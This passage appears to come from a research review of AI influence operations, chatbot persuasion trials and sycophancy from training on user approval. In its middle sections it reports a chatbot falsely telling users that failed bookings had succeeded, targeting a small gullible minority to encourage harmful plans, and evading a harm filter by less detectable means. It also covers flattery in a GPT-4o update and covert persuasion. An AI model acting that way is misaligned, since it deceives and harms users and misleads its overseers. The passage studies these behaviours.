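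Darren Linvill, one of the researchers behind the Storm-1516 study, looked for the accounts by searching Clemson's archive of suspended X accounts for an unusual hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that Linvill identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement and called the episode a "non-story". Some of the posts contained AI-generated cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich while families opened their electricity bills. X's announcement got 3.2 million views, so far more people heard about the posts from X than saw them.

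Linvill thinks X probably suspended the accounts before they could gain followers, since each had posted only two or three times. Their failure may reflect X's detection more than the operators' ability. The search also covered only one hashtag, and the 200 accounts were 0.1 per cent of the network. The rest may have done better, although X gave no evidence that they had.

An older set of removed accounts shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. Shortly before the 2022 midterms, Twitter gave researchers data on six networks, three linked to China and three to Iran. Together they produced 705,864 tweets, and DiResta reports that 592,333, or 84%, received no likes. The most successful tweet had 31,303 engagements. An average is not very informative for data like these, because a few posts can account for most of the attention.

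Suppose one post in 10,000 finds a real audience. An operation that makes 90 posts has less than a 1% chance of reaching one, while an operation that makes 700,000 can expect about 70 successes. If AI doubled the larger operation's output, it could expect about 140, as long as the new posts were as good as the old ones and the platform didn't remove the accounts any sooner. If the platform removed the accounts after half of those posts, the operation would gain nothing from the extra output. The effect of extra output therefore depends largely on how quickly platforms detect it.

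Data on removed accounts are also biased because they cover only operations that a platform caught, and a network that behaves like ordinary users may never appear in them. Counting accounts doesn't help much either. In October 2026, X suspended 13,000 accounts allegedly linked to Iran, China and Russia (Sunil, 2026, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*), but that number doesn't measure how many people the accounts reached.

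People can also wrongly think they have exposed a foreign network. After strikes on data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex, viral posts claimed that Russian bots supporting Germany's AfD, Reform UK and Donald Trump's MAGA movement had stopped posting. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline. This undermines the claim that the strikes had exposed Russian bots, but it doesn't prove there were none, since they could have been running on other servers.

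In these cases, AI made articles, pictures and videos, but public evidence doesn't show that it ran the accounts. AI can run accounts, as the audit of X by Morosini and colleagues showed, though the audit's accounts never replied to anyone. Accounts that could also hold conversations might win real followers and replies, which would be harder for a platform to dismiss as false engagement than a burst of bot views. They could also try to persuade people one at a time, which none of the operations described here did on a large scale.

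Researchers will need data on removed accounts to find out whether such networks attract more attention than earlier ones. Platforms used to release these data regularly, and the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. X did not name any of the accounts it removed in August 2026. Linvill could check X's claim only because Clemson had kept copies of the posts and the company's screenshots happened to include a rare hashtag.

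## Conversational AI: persuasion trials and training on user approval

A feed can only promote existing posts, but a chatbot writes a new reply each time, so it can fit an argument or a compliment to what a person has just said. It could influence people because someone instructs it to persuade them, or because its training rewards replies that people approve of, even if nobody planned the effect.

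### From thumbs-up to training

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust how it behaves. In a common method, people rate or compare its replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The chatbot then replies to many prompts, the reward model scores the replies, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) say in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now also use other material, such as examples generated from written principles, but that human feedback is still central.

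Paid annotators have usually supplied the ratings used to train chatbots. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains why companies might also want to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. These ratings are free, and satisfied users are good for business. But a chatbot has plenty of information about the user it is talking to and usually none about the annotator who will judge its reply, so training on user ratings can teach it which tricks work on which users, not just tricks that work on annotators in general.

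Suppose someone shows a chatbot a weak business plan. A frank reply scores 8 out of 10 for accuracy and has a 40% chance of a thumbs-up. A flattering reply scores 7 and has a 70% chance. If training scores each reply as its accuracy plus 2 times its chance of a thumbs-up, the frank reply wins by 8.8 to 8.4. If the multiplier is 5, the flattering reply wins by 10.5 to 10. As with the weight on replies in a feed, whoever sets the multiplier may not intend to encourage flattery.

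### Manipulating the few users on whom it works

Williams and colleagues tested the effects of training on user approval with simulated users. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, on conversations that the users had rated especially well or badly. In one setting, users talked about their problems as if to a therapist. In others, they asked for help with a booking, advice about a risky choice or an opinion on politics.

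Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged drug use when the user wanted encouragement, and agreed with political views, however extreme. When its booking tool failed, it sometimes told the user the booking had succeeded, because users gave bad ratings when it mentioned an error.

In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic for the therapy conversations. The team therefore made only some of those users exploitable, giving them background details that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% were exploitable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else suitable advice. If it misbehaved only with that 2%, someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

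Two remedies worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, though it improved the chatbot's results on safety tests. The team also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. That stopped the false booking confirmations, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

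The chatbot didn't need to plan far ahead to learn any of this, since the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, as in the recommender simulations. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can learn through training to find and exploit a susceptible minority if one exists, but not how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to do something harmful.

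### The update OpenAI withdrew

A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

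The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and the company did not publish a test without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much that data contributed to the sycophancy.

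How OpenAI decided to release the update may matter as much as how it trained the model. The company first gave the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no formal test for sycophancy at that stage and went ahead because of the users' response. This resembles the loop described earlier, in which managers keep whichever version does best with users. A company could therefore end up with a flattering chatbot even if it never trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

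OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and could block future releases over a model's personality, even when users' ratings looked good. In a comment quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe went further, writing that "including thumbs up data at all is risky".

### Whether people reward flattery

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a live experiment in which people discussed a personal conflict with either a sycophantic chatbot or a less sycophantic one. On the study's rating scales, those who used the sycophantic chatbot considered themselves 1.06 points more in the right and were 0.51 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies 0.38 points higher and were more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. Training on user approval would therefore have favored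 the replies that made people less conciliatory.

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for a similar pattern among users of the company's chatbot, Claude. They used language models to classify conversations so that nobody had to read private chats. They searched for three kinds of "disempowerment potential", which a conversation could have even if no harm followed. The chatbot might distort someone's view of reality, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions and actions that ought to reflect their own values.

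Severe cases were rare in a sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. The most common kind, severe potential to distort reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, a rate that would produce 76,000 cases a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. In these cases, the chatbot usually validated what people already believed, such as a theory that relatives and government agents were stalking them. Less often, it made things up.

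The team also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average when people appeared to have adopted a false belief because of the chatbot, but well below average when people had acted on its advice and showed signs of regret. Users can give a low rating when they notice harm, but those who have come to believe something false may be grateful for the conversation.

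These results fit what Williams and colleagues feared, but they don't establish that people prefer being disempowered. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a difficult message to an ex-partner may give a thumbs-up because the message is well written. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

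A reward model may also be less biased than user ratings. Sharma and colleagues had Claude write up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. Choosing from more replies did not make the selected ones much more or less disempowering. This is a better result than user ratings would suggest, but it also means the reward model did little to discourage such replies.

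### How far one conversation moves opinion

A company or campaign can train a chatbot to change users' minds rather than win their approval. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. The models argued for positions on 707 issues, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

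The average effect was 9.4 points compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The team estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the initial change.

Hackenburg and colleagues report in the journal version that a 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved them 2.9 points more. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were larger, so they could detect smaller differences, and they used different issues and models.

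Giving the models information about a participant, such as age, party and existing opinions, added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, an increase of about 5% and much less than many people had feared. The earlier trials of personalised emails also found small effects. But a chatbot already adapts to each person by responding to their objections, so the comparison measures only the effect of the extra data.

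Instructions to use facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Researchers also trained a reward model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's opinion, and had the chatbot use the best of at least 12. This raised the effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An influence operation could therefore run a persuasive chatbot without help from a large AI company.

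The more persuasive versions were often less accurate. Fact-checking software rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the instructions called for facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. A model that has to keep producing claims may run out of good ones. Falsehood doesn't seem to be what persuades people, though. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

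Rand also worked on experiments on support for candidates, led by Hause Lin and published in Nature in December 2025. In three countries, including the United States before the 2024 election, short conversations with chatbots moved potential voters towards the candidate they had liked less. The effects were often larger than those of television advertisements, according to *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* (Petrova, 2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the results, notes that the chatbots were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the experiments can't show what would happen in an ordinary campaign.

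### Newer models against skilled people

More recent models have been more persuasive than people who persuade others for a living. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, using models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In total, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. The human debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

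| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. Whether participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

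Participants could also donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the effects faded. When the team followed up on the opinion experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The remaining 1.9-point shift in opinion is still notable for a single chat of about 14 minutes. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would add to it, or whether people would agree to have them.

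### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Participants in all of these trials were paid to discuss a topic the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people mostly choose their own topics. They built an assistant with web search, voice and other common features, and had US voters use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups.

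For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. A second group used the ordinary assistant throughout. The third group also used the ordinary assistant, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

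| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (SD) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. Both rows measure movement in the direction the chatbot argued.

The covert effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. The team then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Even so, the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

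Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who received at least one covert argument was 0.068 SD, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users whose earlier chats offered more openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest openings, but their opinions moved no further. A passing mention is probably much weaker than a full argument. The median length of the relevant passages was 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

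The comparison also favours the open conversation because the survey measured its effect immediately, while some people had received the covert arguments weeks earlier. If 36% to 42% of that immediate effect remained after a month, as in the 2025 experiments, it would be about 0.13 to 0.15 SD, still around twice the estimated effect on people who had received a covert argument.

People in the covert group were slightly more likely than users of the ordinary assistant to say that their assistant seemed biased or was trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it, though their actual use did not measurably fall. When the team replayed the start of some conversations with the openly persuasive instructions, a reward model used as a proxy for users' preferences scored the replies 0.41 SD lower than the covert assistant's. A company that trained its chatbot on user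 approval might therefore have some trouble also making it persuade people openly.

The trial may overstate the effect in ordinary use, because participants had to hold at least ten conversations a week to be paid, and few Americans have fixed opinions about basic income. A determined company might have a larger effect than the trial found, because the researchers used only deliberately restrained written instructions and did not train the model to persuade.

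### Who can reach people, and how often

Getting people to talk to a chatbot is also expensive for outsiders. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that, with that expense included, persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $74, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Newer models could lower the figure, but a more persuasive chatbot doesn't help a campaign much if few voters want to talk to it.

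The owner of a popular assistant already has a large audience. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, and Sharma and colleagues give a later figure of more than 800 million. But most of these people talk about things other than elections. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting during one week in September 2026, shortly before the US midterms. In about one in 10,000, the user asked for a voting recommendation.

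Even a small number of requests for voting advice could matter, because the people who make them may be undecided and may do what the chatbot suggests. Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics with a chatbot to be engaged and hard to persuade, which is plausible for people who want to argue but less so for people who ask how to vote. An owner who slanted only the answers to these requests would avoid most of the awkward insertions that made users suspicious, but outsiders could ask the same questions every day and would probably notice the slant.

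Personal agents, which can send messages, make bookings and buy things through a person's connected accounts, can also raise subjects unprompted. An agent that prepares a morning summary selects which news its user sees, much as a feed does. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, exposure nearly doubled in the three weeks after the digest and suggested topics appeared, which suggests that this kind of unprompted selection matters.

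An agent can also change what people do without changing what they think. If it always books with one airline or drafts every letter in a certain tone, the user may accept the result, as with other defaults, because checking takes effort. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which people sent personal messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot gave false reports about its booking tool because the user couldn't see what the tool had done. People who delegate more tasks to an agent will see less of what it does, so their approval will depend more on what it tells them.

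An agent would also be harder for outsiders to audit than a public chatbot, because its choices depend on private email, calendars and past conversations. The persuasion trials provide little evidence about influence through choices that software makes on someone's behalf, since they measured opinions and small donations after a conversation.

### Whether a deployed chatbot has steered a population

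No public study has shown that a chatbot in general use moved a population's beliefs in a direction its owner chose. The most conspicuous attempt to insert a political message, if it was deliberate, came in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues cite the episode as a warning that a company could alter a chatbot's instructions to influence millions of people. The claims were so out of place that they quickly drew public attention, and there is no estimate of how many users believed them.

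The GPT-4o update changed the replies that a very large number of people received, and OpenAI says it did not intend the change. The company's account includes no measurements of users' beliefs or behaviour outside the app. OpenAI might have obtained some in its early test by, for example, asking both groups of users about a recent disagreement, as researchers did in the experiment on sycophancy.

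Even with such a survey, average opinions could hide the effect of flattery, because a chatbot that agrees with everyone pushes people in different directions. Suppose half of its users rate a policy at 40 out of 100 and half at 60, and months of agreement move them to 30 and 70. The average stays at 50, but the gap between the groups doubles. The covert trial would not have detected this, because its chatbot argued against people's existing views.
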